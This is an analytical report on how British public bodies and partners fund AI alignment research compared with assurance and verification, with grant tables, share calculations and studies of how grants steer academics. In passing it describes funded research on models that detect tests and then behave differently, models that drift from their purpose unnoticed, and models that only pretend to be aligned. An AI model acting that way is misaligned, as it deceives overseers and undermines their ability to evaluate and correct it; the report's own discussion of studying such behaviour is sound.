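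AISI's alignment team finds problems like these by working backwards from a safety case. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how the team breaks a broad claim about safety into smaller claims that different researchers can prove or test at the same time. Safety cases are a standard assurance tool. The team uses one to choose which alignment questions to study, so assurance and alignment research don't always compete for the same grant.

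### What the known grants pay for

AISI's announcement links to a full list of recipients but describes only three projects. Universities and institutes have described at least five more. Together they are examples, too few to show how all 60 divide by topic or country:

| Project | Country | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, LawZero | Canada | Scalable oversight |
| Incentives and information, Yale and MIT | United States | Economic theory |
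| Predictable optimisers, Stanford | United States | Theory of training |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment, Stanford | United States | Theory of how misalignment arises |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences, Stanford | United States | Learning what people want |
| Test awareness, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Scheming and interpretability |
| Emergent misalignment, Amii | Canada | Motivational alignment |
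| Rare failures, Amii | Canada | Assurance or alignment |

The project in Tübingen is the clearest example of research on scheming. The ELLIS Institute says that five researchers will work on it full time for two years. They will study how models detect when they are being tested, and why some then behave differently than in ordinary use. They plan to release tests, methods for probing a model's internal activity and code for steering its behaviour, so the project also includes interpretability. AISI probably paid for the project directly, because the announcement from Tübingen names DSIT, AISI's department at the time, as the funder. If so, the project's length shows that AISI was flexible about the recommended four to six months.

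Two of the Stanford projects study AI motives mathematically. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy will build a general model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. The other project, led by John Duchi with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, is on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Neither project is about a particular product or seems likely to fit UKRI's calls on trustworthy systems.

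The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) describes two smaller grants. Linglong Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct a model's behaviour during further training, before it learns to take shortcuts or drifts from its original purpose without the user noticing. Bei Jiang will use statistical tools from other fields that study rare events to estimate how often language models fail in rare ways that ordinary tests miss. Jiang's project would count as assurance if its main result is an error rate, and as alignment if developers use the result to change how they train models.

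AISI's own three examples add to the variety. LawZero is building a component that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that a model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to copy undesirable human behaviour. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will study "memory design". A company can make an AI system forget a conversation, which it cannot do with an employee, and this might offer a new way to influence the system's behaviour.

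The grants have started to produce papers. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges money from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It examines attempts to instil good behaviour during midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. This experimental work on what models learn to aim at is further evidence that the fund supports experiments as well as mathematical theory.

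At least half of these projects concern what a system aims at, or whether it hides its aims. British funders therefore do pay for some research of this kind, but the projects show less about whether British academics receive the money. None of the eight projects has a named leader at a British university, and two more grants went to researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the 60 projects in eight countries without saying how many are in Britain. These ten are a haphazard sample, so many of the other 50 may be in Britain. Even so, it would be wrong to count the whole fund as support for UK universities.

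### Where the £27 million came from

The fund began with more than £15 million and had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026. The announcements give only part of the breakdown:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original backers, July 2025 | Over £15m |
| OpenAI | £5.6m |
| Other additions by February 2026 | About £6.4m |

The original backers were AISI, UKRI, ARIA, two Canadian public research bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and two other private funders. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which may or may not be part of the first £15 million. The second group included OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment funds. CIFAR, one of the Canadian bodies, announced $1 million for a "global AI safety initiative" on 19 February, the same day as the British announcement, so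 the money was probably for this fund.

AISI, UKRI and ARIA do not give their individual contributions in these announcements, so the British public share has to be estimated. None of the partners who joined by February is a British public body. If they supplied all of the extra £12 million, British public money was at most about £15 million, or 56 per cent of the total. If the original sum also included all £5 million of Amazon's credits, the British share was at most about £10 million, and the contributions of Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadians would reduce it further. The British share could exceed £15 million only if one of the British bodies added money in the second stage.

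The partners fund some projects separately instead of pooling all their money. Kong and Jiang each receive $165,000 for a year through CIFAR's programme, with an option to extend, while the grant to the German institute comes from DSIT. Companies may receive investment from private funders in return for shares, while universities and non-profits receive ordinary grants. A project can therefore be part of the Alignment Project without receiving UK public money.

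Official pages also differ on whether the £27 million had been awarded. In February, AISI and the government both called it "available". By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that the first round had "awarded" over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The later wording is probably right, because OpenAI had said its money would support more projects in the current round, and £27 million divided among 60 projects is £450,000 each, well within the advertised range. But the total may include computing credits as well as cash, and awarded money is not yet spent, since AISI pays in arrears and some projects last two years.

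The fund's £27 million, about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, is a lot of money by the standards of alignment research, even though it covers projects lasting up to two years. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's own main funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. DIGIT, a technology news site, instead compared the fund with spending on AI development, called it "a rounding error", and so questioned how seriously the companies and the government took the effort.

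### Money from AI companies

DIGIT questioned the size of the companies' contributions. The list of backers raises a separate concern, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sell the systems that alignment researchers study. A company might steer grants towards methods it wants to use, or away from research that could show its models to be unsafe.

OpenAI's announcement that it was joining, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, says the company's $7.5 million grant will neither create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and will only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects that can receive money. The dates support this. Applicants had to submit full proposals by 15 October 2025, four months before the announcement, so OpenAI's arrival can hardly have influenced what they proposed. The grant also goes through Renaissance Philanthropy,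 which helps to administer it.

The assurance covers only OpenAI, however. AISI's rules let each funder review applications and score them "according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon were backers before applications opened, and AISI has not said in its guidance whether any company used this power. A funder could also affect the portfolio without rejecting anything, by choosing which approved projects to pay for. There is no evidence that a company did so. But applicants who knew the rule might have hesitated to propose a study that would embarrass a backer, and a proposal that was never submitted would not appear in the records.

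OpenAI's stated reasons suggest that its interests overlap with those of academics. It argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and large amounts of computing power, while independent teams can pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a company's plans. It says this independent work would be particularly valuable if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. This argument supports AISI's emphasis on theory, but it also leaves research on the newest models mostly to the companies, which academics who want to test those models for deception might not welcome.

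Relying on company money also makes the fund less secure. OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth of the total, and if it did not contribute again, AISI would have to replace that money or shrink the programme.

### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 grants, it told researchers that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. The government said the same, and AISI repeated it on its research agenda page. By August, the fund's website said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

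AISI gave no reason. The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the money. If all £27 million went to the first 60 or so projects, another round would have needed new contributions, which AISI may not have secured. The extra £120 million for AISI came in October, too late for a summer round. The institute's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July could also have delayed a decision. Both explanations are guesses, and neither implies that ministers turned against alignment.

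AISI still expects to run "further academic grant programs", but it has not named a successor or said whether the new programmes will fund alignment. In the meantime, academics have fewer places to seek funding for ambitious projects. The Challenge Fund's maximum of £200,000 would not pay for a project like the one in Tübingen, with five researchers for two years. UKRI's explainability call in August offered larger grants but was little help to a complexity theorist working on debate, the kind of researcher AISI had spent the previous year trying to recruit.

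## How the totals change with what is counted

Alignment research has accounted for about 17 per cent of the money in the three bodies' main AI safety programmes since 2020. Reasonable people could put the share below 10 per cent or above 50, depending on which programmes they count as alignment, whose money they include and what period they cover.

### Six programmes

The table covers the main grant programmes for AI safety research that are open to universities. The sorting rule assigns each programme to one class, based on most of its work.

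| Programme and funder | Years | Announced | Awarded | Reaching UK universities | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | 2025 to about 2028 | £27m | Over £27m | Unknown; none of the ten grants identified earlier | Alignment |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | 2024 to 2027 | £59m | £22m for cybersecurity; rest unknown | 13 of 22 theory projects | Formal verification |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UKRI) | 2020 to about 2024 | £33m | £32.7m | Nearly all | Assurance |
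| Responsible AI UK (UKRI) | 2023 to 2027 or 2028 | £31m | £12m for its five main projects; rest unknown | Most | Assurance |
| Systemic Safety Grants (AISI) | From 2024 | £8.5m | At most £4m | Unknown | Societal resilience |
| Challenge Fund (AISI) | From 2025 | About £5m, unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | AI security |

The calculations below use the announced sums, except for the Systemic Safety Grants, where they use the amount awarded because it was well below the amount announced. According to the AI Security Institute, these grants covered topics including how to improve AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices". At least one grant could therefore count as alignment, but moving £200,000 to that category would change the overall share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

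The Challenge Fund is the least certain entry. The AI Security Institute's grants page gives a range for each grant but no total for the fund. The £5 million figure is a working assumption, equal to 25 grants of the maximum size. If the fund were twice as large, alignment's share would fall by only half a percentage point.

Sources also differ on the size of UKRI's two programmes. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* lists £11.7 million for the hub and £3 million for each of seven nodes, a total of £32.7 million. UKRI named six nodes at the launch, so the seventh probably joined later. Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’* puts the whole programme at £34 million. For Responsible AI UK, UKRI's original figure was £31 million, but the consortium has since described a £35 million investment. Using both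 higher figures would again lower alignment's share by half a percentage point.

Only £31 million of the funding announced in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* went to Responsible AI UK. The total also includes £8 million for two research fellowships and £2 million for feasibility studies in businesses. Counting all £54 million as assurance would be misleading and would reduce alignment's share to 15 per cent.

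### From 17 per cent to 54

The basic calculation, in millions of pounds, is

27 + 59 + 33 + 31 + 4 + 5 = 159, and 27 ÷ 159 = 0.17.

Of the rest, assurance gets 40 per cent, formal verification 37 per cent, and security and resilience about 3 per cent each. These totals are much stronger evidence that British funders prefer assurance and proof than that they prefer security. Counting individual projects instead of whole programmes raises security's share. Adding ARIA's £22 million of cybersecurity projects and the £3 million security node at Lancaster to the Challenge Fund brings AI security to £30 million, or 19 per cent, slightly more than alignment.

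Other choices change alignment's own share:

| Change to the count | Alignment ÷ total (£m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 ÷ 159 | 17% |
| Class all of Safeguarded AI as alignment | 86 ÷ 159 | 54% |
| Class Safeguarded AI as alignment, except its cybersecurity projects | 64 ÷ 159 | 40% |
| Leave out OpenAI's £5.6m | 21.4 ÷ 153.4 | 14% |
| Count only British public money | At most 15 ÷ 147 | 10% |
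| Count only motivational alignment, if it makes up half of the Alignment Project | 13.5 ÷ 159 | 8% |

The totals depend most on how Safeguarded AI is classified. When the Alignment Project began in July 2025, Transformer wrote that its £15 million "pales in comparison" to ARIA's £59 million, as though both funds were for much the same thing. The comparison was fair then, but ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award four months later, so the 54 per cent figure is based on a plan that no longer exists. The 40 per cent figure is easier to defend because it leaves out work that is plainly about hackers. But it still counts £37 million of theory, software tools and early trials as alignment, and most of the known theory projects are better classed as formal verification.

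OpenAI's contribution affects the totals less than its prominence in the announcements suggests. A stricter count would exclude the other companies, the philanthropists and the foreign governments as well as OpenAI. The table uses the higher of the two earlier estimates of British public money in the Alignment Project. With the lower estimate, £10 million, alignment's share of the total would fall to 7 per cent.

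The 10 per cent figure is a better measure of British public funders' priorities than the 17 per cent figure, because ministers and research councils did not decide how OpenAI or Schmidt Sciences spent their money. But 17 per cent is the better measure of what academics could apply for, since a mathematician with a grant from the fund can study the same problem whether the money came from a taxpayer or a technology company.

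The 8 per cent for motivational alignment is the roughest figure in the table. It assumes that the share found among the eight projects described earlier, one half, holds for the whole fund, but those eight may not be typical and their grants differ in size. If only British public money is counted, the same assumption gives £7.5 million out of £147 million, or 5 per cent.

### Annual spending

Adding up whole budgets gives most weight to long programmes. Dividing each budget by its length shows how much money is available in a typical year, though the lengths are uncertain too. UKRI describes Responsible AI UK as a four-year programme, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* says five. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives 42 months for one node, which is a reasonable guide to the others. Suppose that the Alignment Project's grants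 last two years, the longest period AISI recommended, and that AISI's smaller grants last one. With four years for Responsible AI UK, the annual figures in millions of pounds are

13.5 + 14.8 + 9.4 + 7.8 + 4 + 5 = 54.5,

in the same order as the table of programmes. Alignment's share rises to 25 per cent. Using five years for Responsible AI UK adds less than a point.

These programmes did not all run at once. If the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems nodes started around the end of 2020, they finished in 2024, well before AISI awarded its first alignment grants. Without them, alignment accounts for £13.5 million of £45 million, so in 2026 it may be receiving about 30 per cent of the annual spending on these programmes.

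The 30 per cent annual share is a temporary peak. None of the six programmes was mainly for alignment before the Alignment Project, and its two-year grants will end in early 2028. Unless one of UK AISI's future grant programmes funds alignment, the share could fall almost to zero again. That possible fall would matter more than the current share to an academic deciding whether to build a research group around alignment.

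### Money committed since 2025

The new priorities are clearest in recent decisions, but "committed since 2025" could mean that a funder launched the programme after that date or that it chose the projects after it. The table starts with the narrowest meaning and adds one item at a time:

| What counts as new money | Total | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes launched since January 2025 | £32m | 84% |
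| Also the Systemic Safety awards and ARIA's cybersecurity projects | £58m | 47% |
| Also ARIA's software platform | £72m | 37% |
| Also UKRI's call on explainable AI | £84m | 32% to 46% |

The 84 per cent figure is misleading. It depends on only two funds, and it leaves out ARIA's move into cybersecurity because ARIA changed an existing programme instead of launching a new one. The last row is a fairer measure of recent choices. Its range depends on how UKRI splits its £12.05 million between assurance and interpretability research that belongs under alignment. Counting the grants that Responsible AI UK has continued to award from its older budget would lower the share a little.

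Alignment's share of recent money is roughly twice its share of the total since 2020. This increase counts against the claim that British funders have been moving away from alignment. A critic could reply that a single fund accounts for nearly all of the increase, and that ARIA's leaders moved away from alignment during the same period.

### Grants won abroad

A count of what British academics receive should exclude the alignment grants that went abroad, but the UK government does not say how much went to each of the eight countries with projects.

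Alignment's share of the money spent in Britain would be zero if researchers there received none of the fund, 2 per cent if the eight countries received equal amounts (£3.4 million each), and 9 per cent if half of the fund stayed in Britain. The highest plausible share is 15 per cent, which assumes that every project other than the ten identified earlier is British and received the average grant of £450,000.

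The fund was run from London, so British researchers were more likely to know AISI's staff and hear about it early. For that reason, more than an eighth of its successful projects probably came from Britain. This is a guess, and the ten identified grants do not support it, because all of them went abroad.

These figures leave the other £132 million unchanged, which slightly overstates spending in Britain. Of the 22 theory projects Ammann inherited at ARIA, three are led from universities in Italy or Estonia, and another six are led by people who work for companies, non-profits or themselves. If ARIA divided the £3.5 million it offered for theory equally among the projects, about £2.1 million went to teams led from British universities and £0.5 million to the three led from foreign ones. AISI's two smaller schemes were also open to foreign applicants, but together they make up less than 6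 per cent of the total, so the result would hardly change even if half their money went abroad.

The estimate for foreign grants is the most relevant to the reconstructed criticism, which is about academics in Britain, but it has the least evidence behind it. A list of the 60 grants by country and size would improve the estimate more than further argument about definitions.

### What the table leaves out

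The largest omission is money that academics win for subjects they choose. EPSRC's open competitions will distribute roughly £1,170 million over four years. If 1 per cent of that, almost £12 million, went to alignment, alignment's share of the enlarged total would be 23 per cent. If it went to assurance instead, alignment's share would fall to 16 per cent. Research England's block grants create the same uncertainty.

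The totals also exclude UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI, which UKRI calls the biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030. Adding all of it would reduce alignment's share to 1.5 per cent, but that figure would be useless as a measure of safety priorities because most of the money has nothing to do with safety research. UKRI's strategy also covers, for example, up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for the use of AI in science and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge. Academics might use the computers to study how models acquire goals or for unrelated work such as battery design.

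Including several smaller items left out of the totals would lower alignment's share. The doctoral centres at York and Edinburgh probably cost just under £10 million each, and counting both as assurance would reduce the share to 15 per cent. ARIA also has a newer programme, Scaling Trust, listed with Safeguarded AI under the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere". If Scaling Trust had the same £59 million budget as Safeguarded AI and spent none of it on alignment, the share would fall to 12 per cent.

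The totals exclude AISI's own staff because their salaries are not grants. Those salaries could easily exceed the funding for the academic programmes, since AISI's budget for 2025/26 alone was more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The extra £120 million from HM Treasury could increase the amount left out.

There is also a small risk of counting money twice. ARIA contributes to the Alignment Project, and if its contribution came from the Safeguarded AI budget, that money appears in two rows. The error cannot be larger than ARIA's share of the original £15 million.

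### Other governments and philanthropy

Comparisons between governments have the same problems of definition, and another arises because governments pool their money. A ranking of countries could credit the Alignment Project grants that CIFAR pays for to either Britain or Canada. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the Alignment Project began, but that does not show how much the American government spends on alignment or how it divides its grants.

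Philanthropic funding is much larger than that of the British programmes. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and training or recruiting people for the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million. The six British programmes total about $213 million over roughly eight years, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant.

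Coefficient's totals depend on definitions as much as Britain's do. Transformer's estimate of $12 million for alignment and oversight in 2024 is 7 per cent of the $168 million Coefficient reports for its wider portfolio that year. The Alignment Project makes Britain look like a leading funder when compared with the smaller figure and a minor one when compared with the larger, though both comparisons are now out of date.

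The newest grants suggest that alignment's share of Coefficient's giving has risen. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, supports Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing power. The base is about three times the Alignment Project's worldwide total.

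Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control and on models that only pretend to be aligned. Together the two grants come to at least $178 million, or about 18 per cent of the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If Resolution receives all of its conditional money, the share rises to 23 per cent. Coefficient funds other alignment work too, so its total share for alignment, broadly defined, is probably higher. Even the minimum of 18 per cent is about the same as Britain's 17 per cent.

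The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists Coefficient among 11 funders whose combined giving rises from about $550 million in 2025 to roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of these estimates are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million. But the Alignment Project's $36 million would be small even compared with half the 2026 total. One research non-profit obtained nearly as much as the Alignment Project's sum in a single year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

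This money may not make up for a shortage in British universities. The safety organisations that Coefficient singles out are mostly non-profits with their own research staff, and Resolution pays well above academic levels. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant to alignment researchers elsewhere. Academics in Britain could receive some of it, but Resolution would decide how much, rather than UKRI, ARIA or AISI.

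## How far grants change what academics study

Uneven funding shows what funders prefer, but it changes research only if academics act differently because of it. Suppose UKRI opens a call on assurance, and a computer scientist who studies how models acquire goals wins a grant. She might drop her old subject to work on testing methods, or she might run the same experiments as before and describe them as evidence for assurance. Only the first changes what she studies. In either case, the grant may also pay for two students who learn to write safety cases and still do that work twenty years later.

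The reconstructed criticism holds only if grants greatly change what academics study or have a large effect on students. It is weaker if academics are relabelling their work, because alignment research would then be continuing under other names.

### The price of a new direction

The best-known estimate of how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard. Myers studied more than 400 "requests for applications", which are one-off competitions that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a funder of medical research, runs on subjects it chooses. He measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the aims of each request, then looked at who applied. Some requests offered more money than others, so he could work out how much extra funding made up for a poorer match. His model also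 allowed for competition, since a large grant is less attractive if many rivals want it.

It takes a lot of money to change what scientists study. In a working paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a shift of that size a "qualitatively small difference". ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gives an example of a small shift, in which a vaccine researcher switches to another virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. In the published paper's abstract, Myers gives no dollar figure and writes only that a small change requires a substantial amount of funding.

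A close match with earlier work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So most people who answer a themed call are probably already working on something very close to it. Even so, Myers found that such calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than cover their extra cost.

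Myers's $1 million is about £750,000. A £1 million Alignment Project grant spread over two years is worth £500,000 a year, and AISI's Challenge Fund pays at most £200,000 in total. If it takes as much money to get British computer scientists to change topic as it does American biologists, a grant from either fund would be too small to get an established researcher to make even a minor change, such as switching from one virus to another.

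Grants may redirect AI researchers more easily than biologists. A biologist who switches to a different virus may need new samples, equipment and safety approvals, while a complexity theorist who starts working on debate as an alignment method mainly needs time. AI also changes so fast that many researchers have to change topic every few years anyway. But an AI researcher can often earn much more at a company, which makes any academic grant less of an incentive.

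Evidence from other fields suggests that the length of a grant matters as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American academics how a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen features would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on academics without tenure. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what the academics would actually do. Still, the four to six months that AISI recommends for projects it funds directly looks short for a professor who would first have to learn a new field.

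### British and Swedish grants

Madsen and Nielsen (2024) found a smaller and mostly temporary effect from British grants. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, they compared researchers on themed grants with similar researchers who had proposed their own subjects. The sample of 10,475 covered physics, engineering and bioscience.

An earlier version in Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, sets out the method. The grants came from EPSRC and from the research council for bioscience. Madsen and Nielsen sorted each researcher's papers into 868 topics, according to which papers cite one another, and split them into three groups: papers from before the grant, papers that resulted from it, and later papers. They then measured the similarity of any two groups. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of papers on topic i in the two groups, the similarity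 is

S = Σ PᵢQᵢ ÷ (√ΣPᵢ² × √ΣQᵢ²),

which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the groups have no topic in common. Suppose 80 per cent of a researcher's earlier papers were on verification and 20 per cent on robotics, and that the grant produced equal numbers on verification and machine learning. Then

S = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.82 × 0.71) = 0.69.

The averages were:

| Papers compared | Themed grants | Researchers' own subjects |
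|---|---|---|
| Before and during the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| During and after | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Before and after | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Researchers on themed grants moved further from their earlier topics while the grant lasted, but afterwards the two groups were almost equally close to those topics. When Madsen and Nielsen compared only researchers with similar careers and grants, the gap during the grant was about 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the statistical model.

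Even this may overstate the change, because the "during" papers are only those that researchers reported as results of the grant. A professor could write three papers on the funder's theme while continuing all their other work, and the figures would show them leaving their usual topics and then returning.

The study also has limits as a guide to AI safety. The EPSRC grants date from before 2012, and the study did not compare grant holders with researchers who had no grant. The main analysis divided all of science into only 868 topics, so a move from measuring a network's errors to studying its goals might not show up as a change of topic. Madsen and Nielsen did, however, repeat that analysis with 3,972 topics.

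A more recent study suggests that a call for grant proposals can influence even the applicants it doesn't fund. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, followed applicants to themed calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants' later papers moved towards the subject of the call more than those of comparable scientists who had not applied, and rejected applicants moved as much as the winners.

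One explanation is that writing a proposal gives applicants ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they are rejected. Another is that people apply because they are already moving in that direction. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have fully separated the two. If the first explanation is right, the Alignment Project may have influenced hundreds of researchers it turned down, and UKRI's calls on trustworthy AI may have drawn in many more people than they funded.

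*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that researchers who leave familiar areas for targeted funding may produce less influential work, and it favours funding people already in the field. That advice suits alignment less well, because British universities have few alignment specialists.

### New labels for old work

Academics can change their vocabulary much more easily than their subject. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines American economists after the federal government targeted certain words about gender, race and the environment. Economists with closer ties to federal funding used the listed environmental words less, but they did not write less about the environment, although the estimates are imprecise. The words also became rarer in papers that acknowledged no federal money, to which the ban did not apply. Grant applicants adopt words rather than avoid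 them, but anyone counting keywords could mistake either change in wording for a change of subject.

Madsen points out that broad headings make relabelling easier because more existing work fits under them. "Trustworthy AI" is a very broad heading, so UKRI's programmes may include some alignment research that is not labelled as such.

Relabelling can inflate the figures for alignment too. According to the AI Security Institute, the predictable optimiser at Stanford existed before the Alignment Project funded work on it. The researchers now have a new purpose, asking whether the optimiser can help with alignment, but much of the project might have gone ahead without being labelled alignment research.

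A grant's title also doesn't determine what the researcher goes on to study. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that they often changed direction between winning a grant and publishing. Experiments failed, chance results looked more interesting, or an institution needed its malaria researchers to work on COVID. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. AISI is closer to a train because it pays monthly against agreed milestones.

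### Students and new posts

Grants probably have their most lasting effect on new doctoral students and others who have not yet chosen a speciality because, unlike professors, they have no old subject to return to when the money runs out. The temporary shifts that Madsen and Nielsen found among grant holders may therefore be weak evidence of how the grants affected the students they paid for.

EPSRC's spending commitments on AI training also rose, from £31 million to £102 million between 2016 and 2022, according to an interview published by the University of York. Its commitments on AI technologies rose from £56 million to £128 million over the same period. Most of the training had nothing to do with safety. But the safety-related doctoral centres at York and King's College London chose themes close to assurance, and no UKRI centre has alignment as its main theme.

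The Alignment Project did little to correct this. UK AISI told applicants that the fund would not pay for training, because teams should already have the skills they needed. Doctoral students could not normally lead a project. British funders trained newcomers in assurance for years, while their main alignment fund paid people whom others had trained. This supports the reconstructed criticism more strongly than any evidence that established professors changed topic.

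Academics can still change fields after their early training. *Off the beaten path*, a study of how scientists enter new fields, found that each promotion made academics more likely to enter one. Holding a grant had no such effect, though tentative results suggest that among those who entered a new field, grant holders moved further from their old one.

### Why assurance calls find ready applicants

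Britain has long been strong in formal methods, safety engineering and computer security. York already specialised in assurance before UKRI funded its doctoral centre, and researchers at British universities lead most of ARIA's theory projects. If a close match between a call and a researcher's existing work matters as much as Myers found, a call on verification will quickly attract more strong proposals from such groups than a call on motivational alignment.

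Another possible explanation for the uneven budget is that funders commission assurance research because they know universities can deliver it. But this is partly circular, since earlier grants helped universities develop that ability. Applicants also had a reason to prefer EPSRC's themed calls, which Madsen reports had consistently higher success rates than proposals on researchers' own subjects.

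The cost of experiments also holds back some alignment research. A theorist can study debate without running experiments, and a researcher can pay to send a model prompts to see whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. But finding the computations behind that behaviour requires access to the model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their best systems.

Studying how training produces a particular aim costs even more, because researchers must train models repeatedly. Comparing five training methods, with four runs of each to allow for chance, takes 20 runs. If each run costs £5,000 in computing, the total is £100,000, half the largest Challenge Fund grant. A verification group that already has its proof software faces no comparable cost.

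Open models reduce the problem of limited access. Academics can examine and retrain them, and the best are only months behind closed models, at least at hacking. But they are less useful for studying behaviour that appears only in the newest systems. AISI listed computing power among the needs its alignment fund would meet, and the grants could cover the cost of access. Limited access therefore explains some of the shortage of experiments, but not a shortage of theory.

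### Unmet demand

The Alignment Project received about 800 proposals for 60 grants, which suggests that many researchers wanted money for alignment and had not found enough elsewhere. But demand was lower than that number implies, especially in Britain. The fund was open worldwide, and the first stage required only a short proposal. One person could submit several, and universities could submit any number. AISI also encouraged people rejected by its other two schemes to apply, so some proposals may have begun as security or resilience research.

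The 41 proposals that AISI shortlisted but did not fund are better evidence, because its researchers had already judged them worth developing. At the average grant of £450,000, they would have cost about £18 million. Some may have had serious faults that the panel found later. AISI has not said how many of the 41 came from Britain.

The number of applicants could also understate demand. Projects were due to start within two weeks of the funding decision, which may have deterred academics who needed to recruit someone first.

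British academics have said little in public about whether funders influence their choice between assurance and alignment. The closest testimony is about UKRI in general. In *Written evidence submitted by Byron Hyde (UKI0007)*, Hyde, who works at Bristol and Bangor, told the Public Accounts Committee that UKRI benefits from broad priorities and from letting researchers shape what it funds. Hyde urged MPs to remember the value of open competitions if they wanted more commissioned calls. There appears to be no published survey of how British alignment researchers fund their work, and no named academic who reports leaving alignment for a grant in assurance.

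### A verification group with two calls

A hypothetical group of one professor and two postdoctoral researchers proves that software meets its specification. One postdoc's contract ends in nine months. Two funders each offer £600,000, one for verified server software and the other for research on scalable oversight.

The professor puts the chance of winning the verification grant at 25 per cent, so applying is worth

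0.25 × £600,000 = £150,000.

For the oversight grant she estimates 10 per cent, because reviewers will see no relevant publications. If the group wins, it will also spend months learning the subject, which she counts as a loss of £150,000. Applying is then worth

0.10 × (£600,000 − £150,000) = £45,000.

The oversight grant would have to be £1.65 million, nearly three times as large, for the two applications to be equally attractive. If the professor met an alignment researcher who agreed to join the project, her estimate of the group's chance might rise to 20 per cent and the cost of learning might fall to £50,000. A grant of £800,000 would then be enough, so the introduction would have the same effect for this group as an extra £850,000. AISI's conference for mathematicians and verification specialists might therefore have moved more people into alignment research per pound than larger grants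 would.

If the professor wins the verification grant, she keeps her postdoc and her topic. She would probably have sent much the same proposal to EPSRC's open competition without the call, so the grant changes the size of her group more than what it studies. She could also apply to the alignment funder with a proposal to verify the software used to train AI models, which would be close to relabelling her existing work. If she believes that misaligned AI is the more important problem, she might choose the oversight call despite the arithmetic.

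### Separating steering from selection

UKRI's own evaluation cannot show how far grants change what academics study. The University of Southampton notes that the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme was part of the Strategic Priorities Fund. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) covers the whole £831 million fund, which made up only 1 to 2 per cent of UKRI's grants. The evaluators found that the fund increased spending in several priority areas, but could not measure what those areas would have received without it. By the end of April 2025, only five of the fund's 34 programmes had completed a final impact evaluation.

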